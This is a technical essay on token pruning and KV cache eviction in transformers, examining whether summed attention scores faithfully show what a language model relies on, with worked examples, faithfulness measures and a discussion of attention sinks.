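# Token pruning as an interpretability signal: do attention-based importance scores show what a language model relies on?

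## Attention weights, importance scores and faithful explanation

Token pruning methods reduce the computation a language model needs by discarding part of the text during processing. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and more tokens require more computation. A pruning method gives each token an importance score, usually based on the model's attention weights, and drops the tokens with the lowest scores. Some designers of these methods have also argued that the remaining tokens explain the model's answer, since the answer was the same without the rest. Whether that inference is sound depends on what an attention weight measures and on what counts as explaining an answer.

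### From tokens to attention weights

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then updates these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a position after a given layer is called the hidden state of that position. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately.

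The attention step uses several attention heads that run in parallel. At every position, each head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. To update position *t*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *t* with the key at every position *i* that *t* has access to. (In a model that writes text, these are *t* itself and the positions before it.) The dot product is a single number that increases as the two vectors become better aligned. The head divides these numbers by a constant to keep them moderate, then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The results are all positive and add up to 1. For example, scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

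These results are the attention weights. Writing $a_{ti}$ for the weight that position *t* gives to position *i*, and $v_i$ for the value vector at *i*, the head computes

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_i a_{ti}\, v_i$$

The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. That sum contains everything position *t* receives from other positions through this head, so it is natural to read the weights as a record of what the model used. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

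The transformer architecture makes it harder to treat attention weights as a measure of what a model relies on. Through the residual connection, each layer adds its result to the existing hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore describe the hidden state as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This means a token can affect the prediction at its own position without any head attending to it. They also stress that a head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it carries over. Two tokens with the same attention weight may therefore pass on different content, or different amounts of it.

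Mixing between words also makes attention weights harder to interpret. After the first layer, the hidden state above the word "bank" already holds information from the words around it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, make this point about recurrent networks, an older architecture, and argue that the weight belongs to the word in its context, not the word alone. The mixing can be extensive in transformers. Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *PoWER-BERT*, studied BERT, a transformer that classifies a text from the vector at one special position at the start. When they classified film-review sentences from other positions instead, accuracy fell by only 1.2% on average, from a baseline of 92.43%. By the last layer, almost any position carried enough information about the whole sentence to classify it, which they call "diffusion of information".

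A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The model keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token. *Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 320 GB of cache for a text of one million tokens, which is far more than most graphics processors hold. Cache eviction, which is token pruning applied to the KV cache, deletes the keys and values of some tokens to free memory.

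### Adding the weights up

A summed attention score is the total attention that a token receives. For one head, the score of token *i* is the sum of the weights that all positions *t* give to it. Most methods go on to add up over heads, and some over layers as well. With $\ell$ for the layer and *h* for the head, the general form is

$$S_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{t} a^{(\ell,h)}_{ti}$$

Goyal and colleagues sum over positions and heads within a layer, while Wang, Zhang and Han (2020), in *SpAtten*, accumulate the total across layers. Both then rank the tokens by *S* and keep the highest-scoring ones.

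In models that generate text, summing the attention each token receives favors earlier tokens. If each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first gives itself a weight of 1, the second gives 0.5 to each of two tokens, and the third gives a third to each of three. The summed scores are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33, and they differ only because of token order. *AhaKV* (2025) proves more generally that, under mild assumptions, the expected score falls steadily with position. One correction is to divide a token's score by the number of steps it has spent in the cache, as Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning how to Forget*.

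Such a score is useful because finding the best set of tokens to keep by trial is impractical. There are about 5 × 10^20 ways of choosing 20 tokens out of 100, and a real prompt may have thousands. *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known eviction methods, describes the search as a combinatorial problem and avoids it by using the summed score. The model has to compute the attention weights anyway, so adding them up takes almost no extra computation. Strictly, eviction should depend on how much attention a token will receive from text the model has not yet written. Zhang and colleagues found that sums over past attention worked as well as sums that included future attention.

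The score takes very little extra arithmetic, but obtaining it now requires software written to return it. FlashAttention, the technique behind most fast attention code, computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights, as *LongFlow* (2026) explains. Seeger and colleagues say that none of the fast routines derived from FlashAttention return the sums, and that this is the main reason few people use H2O despite its good results. They have written a routine that does return them.

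### Faithful and plausible explanations

Colouring the high-scoring tokens in a prompt produces a heat map that looks like an explanation and can be read at a glance. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse these two properties.

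Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of unfaithful explanations with a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge is worse off than with no explanation, because he trusts the prediction for reasons that played no part in it. Showing that an explanation helps people doesn't prove that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output.

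Human approval therefore cannot test faithfulness. Tutek and Šnajder start from the correct definition of faithfulness, but they make it precise by checking whether attention falls on the words a human reader considers relevant to the task. This tests plausibility, not faithfulness. A model that classifies film reviews by the director's name would fail the test even if its attention weights perfectly reflected its reliance on the name.

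Researchers usually test faithfulness by intervention. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, say that a set of tokens influences a model when removing those tokens would substantially affect what it generates. In the same sense, a model can be said to rely on a token if removing or changing it would change the output. This definition does not involve attention, so whether attention weights track reliance is an open empirical question. The definition also applies to sets of tokens, which matters when a text repeats information. If a prompt gives a date twice, deleting only one mention may change nothing, while deleting both changes the answer.

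*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turned the idea into two measures that are now standard. Let $m(x)$ be the probability the model gives to its original answer on the full input *x*, and let *r* be the set of tokens the explanation picks out.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

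Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with "forest" at a probability of 0.90. Without the highlighted tokens, the probability drops to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. A large drop is good because it means the tokens mattered. With only the highlighted tokens, the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Despite the name, low sufficiency is good, because it means the highlighted tokens are nearly enough on their own. Applying these measures to importance scores requires choosing how many of the top-ranked tokens to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

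Neither measure specifies how to remove a token. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, list three procedures: deleting the token and closing the gap, setting the attention paid to it to zero, or replacing it with a neutral mask token. The model may also react to the damage to the text, not just to the missing word. Liu and colleagues add that a faithful score should get the direction of an effect right as well as its size. In the review "a dull opening, but a superb film", the word "dull" counts against a positive verdict, so deleting it would make the model more confident in that verdict. An attention weight lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot show whether a word supports or opposes the verdict.

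The ERASER results show that a more plausible explanation is not always more faithful. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared the weights of a single attention layer with LIME, which alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Attention agreed better with the passages that people had marked as evidence (0.417, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores). The two were almost level on sufficiency. Attention was therefore some guide to what the model relied on, but a weaker one than its agreement with human readers suggested. On a fact-checking task, attention was hardly any use by the comprehensiveness measure, scoring 0.037 against 0.034 for random scores and 0.212 for LIME.

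Faithfulness comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it should be judged that way. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

### Three claims about the score

People who say that a summed attention score shows "what matters" to a model may mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

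1. The pruning claim: the score tells us which tokens can be dropped cheaply.
2. The influence claim: the score tells us which tokens influenced the output.
3. The reasoning claim: the score shows how the model reasoned.

The pruning claim mostly concerns the lowest-ranked tokens. Devoto and colleagues, who use a refined score that also counts the size of the value vectors, report removing up to 60% of the cache while preserving performance. If the answer to a 10,000-token prompt depends on twelve tokens, a method that keeps 4,000 succeeds as long as it keeps those twelve, whether they rank near 5th or near 3,900th. This is excellent engineering but close to worthless as an explanation, because it doesn't distinguish the twelve tokens the answer depends on from the other 3,988 that were kept.

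Timing creates a second difference between the pruning claim and the influence claim. By the middle of the computation, other positions may already have absorbed a token's information. A pruning method can then discard the token without changing the answer, even though deleting the same word from the prompt would change it. Goyal and colleagues measured this diffusion of information in BERT. It explains why late pruning has so little effect on the output, and why that small effect is poor evidence that a word did not matter.

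When Zhang and colleagues masked the tokens with the highest summed scores, accuracy fell drastically. This shows that accuracy depends on those tokens as a group, but not that they contain the grounds for any particular answer. They also found that a word's score correlates strongly with how often it occurs together with other words in the data. A token that is necessary for processing text in general will rank high on every prompt.

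Even a score that measured each token's influence perfectly would not show how the model reasoned. If the prompt is "17 + 25 =", deleting either number will change the answer, so a perfect score would mark both, whether the model carried out the addition or recalled the sum from its training data. Much of the difference would lie in the feed-forward steps, which work on one position at a time and are not recorded in the attention weights. A list of scores also cannot represent how tokens affect each other. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that reading a heat map as an explanation assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently. In "not bad", however, what "bad" contributes depends on "not".

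## How token pruning ranks tokens, and why it was called interpretable

In 2020, Wang and colleagues published SpAtten, a pruning algorithm and a design for a chip that runs it. They built it for speed but also listed interpretability among its advantages over two rival chips, A3 and MNNFast.

SpAtten argues that human language is redundant and that many tokens, such as prepositions, articles and adverbs, are "structural and meaningless". But deleting a fixed list of such words would be unsafe, because "not" and "never" are adverbs, and "flights to Boston" differs from "flights from Boston" only in its preposition. SpAtten therefore ranks the tokens separately for each input, using attention weights that the model already computes.

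### SpAtten's running total

The method, cascade token pruning, gives every token a running score that starts at zero. Each layer then goes through four steps:

1. The layer computes its attention weights in all heads.
2. The algorithm adds up the attention each token received, over all positions and heads, and adds the result to the token's running score.
3. It keeps the *k* tokens with the highest running scores, where *k* is a preset share of the tokens still in the model.
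4. It removes the others for good. Later layers compute no query, key or value vectors for them and skip their feed-forward steps too.

Suppose a model with one attention head processes the text "film is so fun". Every position can attend to every other, and the algorithm drops one token after each layer.

| Token | Attention received in layer 1 | Attention received in layer 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
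| film | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| is | 0.5 | (removed) | (removed) |
| so | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| fun | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The layer 1 column adds up to 4.0 because the attention weights from each of the four positions sum to 1. "Is" has the lowest score, so the algorithm removes it. Three positions remain in layer 2, so that column adds up to 3.0. The algorithm then compares the running totals, drops "so" and keeps "film" and "fun". It keeps "film" only because of the attention that token received in layer 1.

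Some of the information in "is" may have moved to other positions before the token was pruned. This can happen with any token, because Wang and colleagues typically left the first 15% of layers unpruned, which is about two of the twelve layers in the smaller version of BERT. A list of surviving words omits any information that came from the removed words.

Wang and colleagues set the pruning ratios in advance, trying several for each task and choosing ones that preserved accuracy, and they pruned longer texts more heavily. The number of surviving tokens therefore doesn't show how many the model needed either. If the settings leave three tokens in a sentence of a given length, every sentence of that length keeps three.

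They also retrained the models for two hours on average after adding pruning, to recover lost accuracy. Each retrained model therefore learned to work without the removed tokens, so the tokens it keeps may be a poor guide to what the original model relied on.

For GPT-2, which generates text, the running score carries over from one generated token to the next. Each head adds the attention weights from every position while the model processes the prompt, then adds one more set for each token it generates. Wang and colleagues justified carrying the score over by the intuition that a token unimportant for one output token should be unimportant for the others. That will often be true, but a model summarising a contract may not need the termination date until its last sentence, and the date may already have been pruned by then.

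### PoWER-BERT and the choice of layer

PoWER-BERT, which Goyal and colleagues had published eleven months earlier, also removes tokens permanently but uses only the attention weights of the current layer. In the film example, the scores from layer 2 alone are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, so PoWER-BERT would drop "film" and keep "so" and "fun". A reader who took the remaining tokens as the model's reasons would get two different explanations from the same attention weights, only because the designers chose different ways to add up the scores.

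The two methods also set the number of tokens to keep differently. Goyal and colleagues determined it during a temporary training phase, in which they multiplied the vector at each place in the ranking by a learned number between 0 and 1. A penalty pushed these numbers down, more strongly in deeper layers. The sum of a layer's numbers, rounded up, set how many tokens to keep there. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model started with 256 positions, kept 153 after the first layer and ended with 5 after the twelfth. Over all layers, it processed 868 vectors instead of 3,072.

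Unlike the SpAtten paper, the PoWER-BERT paper directly tests whether the score tracks influence. Goyal and colleagues took BERT models trained to classify film-review sentences and removed only one position at one layer at a time, from the highest-scoring position to the 128th. For each rank, they measured the mutual information between the original classifications and the new ones, which is how well one set predicts the other. Its maximum here was about 0.69, which would mean the two sets matched perfectly. Removing a high-ranked position lowered mutual information more than removing a low-ranked one, and in later layers it neared its maximum closer to the top of the ranking.

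This test supports the influence claim, but only to a limited extent. It averages over many sentences, so it can show that the top-ranked token usually matters more than the fiftieth, but not that the ranking is right for any one sentence. Goyal and colleagues padded the sentences to 128 positions here, twice the length they used for the same data elsewhere. Many of the low ranks therefore probably held padding, which even a crude score could place below words. They also removed a hidden state partway through the model, which is not the same as deleting the word from the text.

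A comparison with random selection supports a similarly modest reading. Goyal and colleagues measured 88.3% accuracy when they used the attention score to choose which positions to keep, and 85.7% when they kept the same number at random.

The paper also shows two sentences of twelve tokens, which its method cut to seven, then four, then two. The first layer removed punctuation and common function words. The paper concedes that later layers "may seem to eliminate more relevant word-vectors", but explains that the remaining positions had already absorbed the information. On this account, the last two positions hold the meaning of the whole sentence, so they need not correspond to the two words that determined the model's prediction.

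### Summed attention in the cache

H2O (2023) applied the summed score to cache eviction. Zhang and colleagues called the tokens with the highest sums "heavy hitters" and gave the cache a fixed size, half for heavy hitters and half for the most recent tokens. Each time the model generates a token, each head adds its attention weights over the tokens in its cache to those tokens' running scores. Once the cache is full, each new token pushes the oldest token out of the recent half, and the head evicts the lowest-scoring token outside that half. Later steps can't attend to the evicted token.

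SpAtten adds scores across heads and layers and keeps one list of tokens for the whole model. H2O keeps a separate list for each head in each layer. Zhang and colleagues argued that a token's importance varies between heads, and in their comparison H2O slightly outperformed SpAtten on three question-answering tasks. Separate lists make explanation harder, because a model with 40 layers of 40 heads has 1,600 of them, and they may disagree. Someone who wants a single heat map has to merge them, which discards the variation between heads that justified keeping separate lists.

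The method protects recent tokens because the score alone is inadequate. A new token has had no time to collect attention, even if the model relies on it heavily. When Zhang and colleagues kept only heavy hitters, the accuracy of OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, fell from 78.51% to 67.25% on questions about everyday physics. When they also kept recent tokens, it was 78.45%. So the model depended on tokens that the summed score ranked too low to keep.

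Zhang and colleagues also recognised that the score favours early tokens and tried ranking by average attention instead of the total, but performance got worse. The total was better for deciding which tokens to keep, even though the average looks like a fairer measure of how much attention a token attracts. Perhaps a model relies on its earliest tokens more than their average attention would suggest.

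### The argument from residual connections

Wang and colleagues argued that attention measures a token's importance because a token with a larger attention weight has more influence on the head's output. In the first layer, the value vectors come straight from the input tokens. In later layers they come from hidden states that mix several tokens, but the residual connection carries each token's original vector forward, so the value vectors are, in their words, "still largely determined by input tokens". Adding up the weights over several heads and layers makes the measure more reliable.

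Ranking tokens by attention weight assumes that the value vectors are of similar size. SpAtten also prunes attention heads, but Wang and colleagues did not make that assumption when they ranked those. They scored each head by the size of its output, which depends on the value vectors as well as the weights.

The claim about residual connections is harder to assess because it depends on how much of a later value vector still comes from the original token and how much from its neighbours, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. Residual connections do preserve something of the original token. However, Goyal and colleagues had compared every pair of hidden states in BERT on film-review sentences, the same model and data that Wang and colleagues used to illustrate SpAtten, and found that the hidden states became more alike from layer to layer. Similar vectors need not hold the same information,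 but Goyal and colleagues could also classify a sentence from almost any position in the last layer. By then, "largely determined by input tokens" may be true only in the sense that every vector is determined by all the tokens in the sentence.

The two papers' explanations conflict. Goyal and colleagues explained that late pruning does little harm because information has spread across positions, leaving most of them redundant. But to the extent that information has spread, a surviving position no longer stands for its own word, and Wang and colleagues' explanation of why the survivors are meaningful depends on information having mostly stayed where it was. Both effects can be present, in proportions that probably change from layer to layer. But if the survivors are revealing because little mixing has occurred, mixing can't also explain why late pruning is harmless.

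Adding up attention scores from more layers doesn't solve the problem either. Summing smooths out accidental differences between heads, but it doesn't remove a distortion that most heads share, such as the advantage of early tokens in GPT-2.

Unlike an ordinary heat map of attention weights, pruning guarantees that later layers use only the surviving positions, because they cannot attend to a token after the algorithm removes it. However, this guarantee applies to positions, while readers want an explanation in terms of words.

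### Three displays and an untested story

Wang and colleagues illustrated their claim with three inputs, and their project page shows similar ones. In the first, BERT classified a sentence as positive, and the words left after pruning included "remember", "admire" and "resolve confusion". They wrote that "we can easily interpret why" BERT produced this result. In the second, BERT scored the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. The algorithm removed words such as "your" and "is" and kept "upset" in one sentence and "bothering" in the other. In the third, GPT-2 continued a text with the word "English" after the algorithm had removed nearly everything except "Du", "translate" and "into".

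In the first two displays, the words left after pruning are the ones a person would pick as important. This makes the displays plausible, but not necessarily faithful to what the model relies on. In the similarity example, the scores don't show that the model matched "upset" with "bothering". Each word has a separate total, and both totals could be high because of attention from within the words' own sentences.

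"Translate" and "into" are natural clues for "English", but the connection to "Du" is less obvious. Wang and colleagues suggested that the model "may find the name 'Du' not typical in English", which would indicate that the text is to be translated into English. They did not test this explanation.

A test would replace "Du" with other names, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and record the probability that GPT-2 gives to "English" as the next word. If the explanation is right, "Smith" should lower that probability and "Nguyen" should leave it roughly the same. If the probability were 0.60 with "Du" and 0.58 with "Smith", the name would have made almost no difference, and "translate" and "into" were probably enough, since "English" often follows them. The test should use many names of each kind so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual name. It also needs a control that makes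 the same kind of replacement to a word SpAtten dropped early. If that changes the probability just as much, the ranking has not picked out the words that matter. The test should include GPT-2 without pruning, because the question is what the model relies on when it has the whole text.

SpAtten's score includes attention from every position in the prompt, not just the last one, where the model predicts the next word. "Du" may therefore have survived for some reason other than its effect on the prediction of "English". For example, the words right after "Du" might attend to it because it helps the model identify whom the text is about, and that attention could have been enough to keep it.

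Even a large effect of the name would show only that "Du" influenced the answer. Du Fu is a famous Chinese poet, and the training data may well contain many mentions of English translations of his work. "Du" could then make "English" more likely by association, without anything in the model that corresponds to judging how typical the name is. Comparing little-known foreign names with those of widely translated authors would help separate the two explanations.

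Wang and colleagues also described their result more cautiously, writing that pruning "shows which tokens are attended most by the model". This is true by construction, because the algorithm ranks tokens by the attention they receive. The further claim that these tokens explain why the model gave its answer needs evidence.

Anagnostidis, Pavllo and colleagues (2023) later made a similar claim for a different pruning mechanism in *Dynamic Context Pruning for Efficient and Interpretable Autoregressive Transformers*. They added a small set of trainable parameters to each layer of GPT-2 to determine, at each new token, which earlier tokens the layer should drop. A penalty during training encourages the model to drop more. A dropped token stays dropped for the rest of the text, but only in that layer. Results got worse when they made removals carry over into deeper layers, as SpAtten does. This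 fits the view that different layers need different tokens, and it counts against a single list of important words.

Anagnostidis and colleagues promised "valuable insight into the model's decision-making process" in their abstract. They supported this with an example, counts of which parts of speech the model kept, and the observation that punctuation triggered most removals. They found the punctuation pattern intuitive, since details inside a sentence matter less once the sentence is over. The pattern is interesting as a description of when the retrained model generally discards tokens, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted a particular word. They themselves called for more interpretability research to understand the differences between layers.

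Some designers of pruning methods no longer accept the premise. In *Attribution-Driven Adaptive Token Pruning for Transformers*, Yan, Hui and Xu list "Attention ≠ true token contribution" among the problems with existing methods. They instead rank tokens by integrated gradients. This technique estimates a token's contribution from how the output responds as the token's vector changes gradually from a neutral starting value to its actual value.

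### What people made of attention displays

SpAtten's examples rely on the reader's sense that the surviving words are reasonable. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured how far that sense can be trusted. Their model was a recurrent network with a single attention layer, so the results don't transfer directly to transformers. It classified how one party in a sentence felt about another, as in "I respect my collaborator". They trained one version normally and another with a penalty whenever its attention differed from the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, such as "respect".

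Using MPQA, a collection of opinions from news articles, they showed crowd workers the attention of both versions and gathered about 700 judgements. The workers found the trained attention sensible in 93.3% of cases and the ordinary attention in 87.9%. They preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the ordinary attention 18.0%; the rest were draws. Both versions had classified all the sentences correctly, which probably made the attention seem more sensible, because a highlighted word looks more like a reason when the answer is right.

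To check faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues then masked the words of each sentence one at a time and noted which one lowered the model's confidence most. They went down the list of words, ranked by attention, until they reached that word. With the trained attention on MPQA, this took 16.98 words on average, and the words ranked above the most influential one held 68.8% of the total attention. Although people had approved of the display more than nine times out of ten, it was a poor guide to the word the model relied on most.

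Zhong and colleagues described 68.8% as worse than the 50% they expected by chance. That comparison is too harsh, because chance gives 50% when attention is spread evenly but can give more when attention is concentrated. If one word takes 70% of the attention and a different word is the most influential, then words with more attention than the influential one will hold at least 70% of the total, even if attention and influence are unrelated. The 68.8% result is good evidence that attention weights failed to identify the most influential word, but weak evidence that they were systematically biased against it.

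The same training worked on a second collection, in which sentences describe one thing as helping or harming another. For correct predictions, the number of words to check before reaching the most influential one fell from 8.46 to 2.02. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the annotations explained the difference from MPQA. In the second collection, annotators usually marked one or two words as evidence, such as "hurt". In MPQA, the marked evidence was longer and included words the model could ignore, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". So attention can be faithful in some models and tasks, but the crowd study shows that human approval can't be used to tell which ones.

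Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked the more practical question of whether such displays help people know when to trust a model. Their experiment was narrower than the title. The model classified photographs of birds, and "attention" meant five kinds of heat map that highlight parts of an image, none of which displayed a language model's attention weights. Akula and Zhu chose images because earlier work had found that heat maps track what matters to a model better in images than in text, and they wanted to know whether a reasonably faithful display would be useful.

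They assigned 180 people at random to nine groups. Everyone saw a series of images with the model's predictions, and eight of the groups also saw one type of explanation, either one of the five heat maps or one of three alternatives. Participants then judged whether the model would classify new images correctly. People who had seen heat maps did not do significantly better than people who had seen no explanation. Two of the alternatives did help. One named concepts that mattered to the prediction, such as stripes for a zebra, and the other described how the image would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

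Participants also rated the heat maps as less useful than the other explanations, giving them between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the others. When Akula and Zhu asked people to judge which of three networks was the most reliable, heat maps again gave no advantage over seeing the predictions alone. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, a heat map shows only which parts of the input mattered. To predict a model's next mistake, a person also needs some idea of how the model interpreted those parts, which a list of surviving tokens doesn't show either.

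## What the mathematics says a summed attention score leaves out

Algebra can partly answer whether an attention score is faithful, which human approval can't show. Examples with only three or four tokens show how far a summed attention score can depart from what the model computes.

### What a token adds and what its deletion changes

Consider a single head at a single position. It gives token *i* the weight $a_i$, and its output is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. Suppose a cache eviction method deletes token *i*. The softmax now divides by a smaller total, so each remaining weight grows by the factor $1/(1-a_i)$, which brings their sum back to 1. The new output is

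$$o_{-i} = \frac{o - a_i v_i}{1-a_i}$$

and subtracting it from the old output gives the exact effect of the deletion:

$$o - o_{-i} = \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(v_i - o)$$

The fraction depends only on the attention weight. The bracket compares the token's value vector with the head's output, and a summed attention score has no corresponding term. Removing even a token with half of the attention would not change the head's output if the token's value vector equaled that output.

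If a head attends to three tokens with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their value vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 10, the head's output is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.2.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Output without the token | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 2.80 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

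The order of the three tokens is A, B, C by attention, C, B, A by direct contribution to the output (weight times value), and A, C, B by the effect of deleting them. Token B receives twice as much attention as C, but deleting C changes the output about twenty times as much as deleting B.

How often this matters depends on how much value vectors vary in real models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured direct contributions in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. They multiplied each attention weight by the length (norm) of the value vector after the head's output matrix had transformed it. Within a head, these lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Weight and length were almost unrelated for ordinary words (a rank correlation of −0.06), but negatively correlated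 for the special marker that separates two texts (−0.69). This marker received a great deal of attention but had a short vector, so it contributed little.

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words had longer value vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Attention weights correlated much less with rarity (0.06, or 0.28 without punctuation and special markers). So BERT reduces the influence of common words mostly through shorter value vectors. This weakens the case for SpAtten's score, since Wang and colleagues expected low attention to pick out "structural and meaningless" words. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched translated words to their source words more accurately with weighted norms than with attention weights alone.

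Several eviction methods from 2026 rank tokens by the deletion formula. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) derive it in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* to show that attention alone is insufficient, but found it only a minor refinement in their benchmarks. Go and Park (2026) use the same formula in *PeekKV* and trace the algebra to an earlier method called CAOTE. Both methods also apply the head's output matrix, because a change in the head's output matters only as far as it reaches the hidden state.

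Other methods multiply attention by the size of the value vector, which approximates a token's direct contribution to the output. *AhaKV* multiplies its attention score by a smoothed version of the value vector's squared norm. Shijo and Yoshihama (2026), in *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction*, predict future attention and combine it with the value norm. They note that this measures how much a token adds to the output, not what would happen if the token were removed. The effect of removal is the more relevant measure of what a model relies on.

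Single deletions still don't settle which group of tokens matters. For a set *J* of tokens with total weight $P_J$, Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the joint effect, which in the notation used here is

$$o - o_{-J} = \frac{\sum_{i \in J} a_i\,(v_i - o)}{1 - P_J}$$

Deleting A and C together leaves only B and changes the output by just 0.2, to 1.0. Deleting A alone changes the output by 2.8, and deleting C alone changes it by 0.98, but these effects have opposite signs and mostly cancel. If the cache had room for one token, the best choice would be B, which is not first in any of the three rankings.

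The DropKV paper proves that finding the best set of tokens to evict is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently for large inputs. As a shortcut, DropKV evicts the tokens with the smallest individual effects. Zhang and colleagues prove that this shortcut comes close to the best choice if the candidates have small weights and their effects point in roughly the same direction. The condition on directions held in 77% to 91% of the cases they checked in three language models. On small sets, where they could try every option, the shortcut's error was typically at most 1.16 times the smallest possible error.

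That guarantee is reassuring for eviction, which mostly removes tokens that receive little attention. It may not apply to the tokens an explanation is about, which are at the top of the ranking and can have large weights. The deletion formula is also exact only within one head, with the queries and all other hidden states held fixed. Deleting a word from the prompt has wider effects, because the model then recomputes every later position without it.

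### Attention sinks

Token A in the example is a simple attention sink. It receives most of the attention but passes on no content. In language models, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special marker at the start of every text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads in which the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, these made up 99% of heads on ordinary text and 91% on sequences of random tokens. If the first token ranks highest on both kinds of input, its rank reveals very little about the content of a particular text.

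In these models, the first token can attend only to itself, so the text that follows doesn't affect its hidden state in any layer. If the first token is always the same start marker, its value vector is also identical for every prompt. Attention to the marker therefore can't bring in any information about the prompt, even if the marker receives most of a head's attention.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists attention sinks in BERT, in models that process images and in several other kinds of transformer. It describes a common explanation based on the softmax. The attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. If the attention goes to a token with a small value vector, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

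*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the paper's example, the start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so attending to the marker effectively turns the head off.

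Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a sink. In the task he studied, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. A model with one attention layer and no sink would spread its attention over ordinary tokens, so to output zero it would have to shrink their value vectors to almost nothing. But then it couldn't compute their average at the trigger. A single-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore give nearly all its attention to the first token at every non-trigger position.

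For a model with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink, using an attention function whose weights don't have to add up to 1. The proof concerns an artificial task, but experiments on language models are consistent with it. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters with another unnormalised form of attention, no sinks emerged.

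Switching heads off may help a model by limiting how much information mixes between positions. Each attention step mixes some, and too much mixing would make the hidden states hard to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this down. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the start marker. In small models they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent with training texts of 128 tokens and common with much longer ones. This account is compatible with Ran-Milo's proof, since a head that is switched off doesn't mix anything.

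Deleting a sink can do great damage even though it carries little content. If its value vector is close to zero, the deletion formula reduces to $o_{-i} = o/(1-a_i)$. When a head gives the sink 0.95 of its attention, which keeps the head's output small, deleting the sink makes that output twenty times as large.

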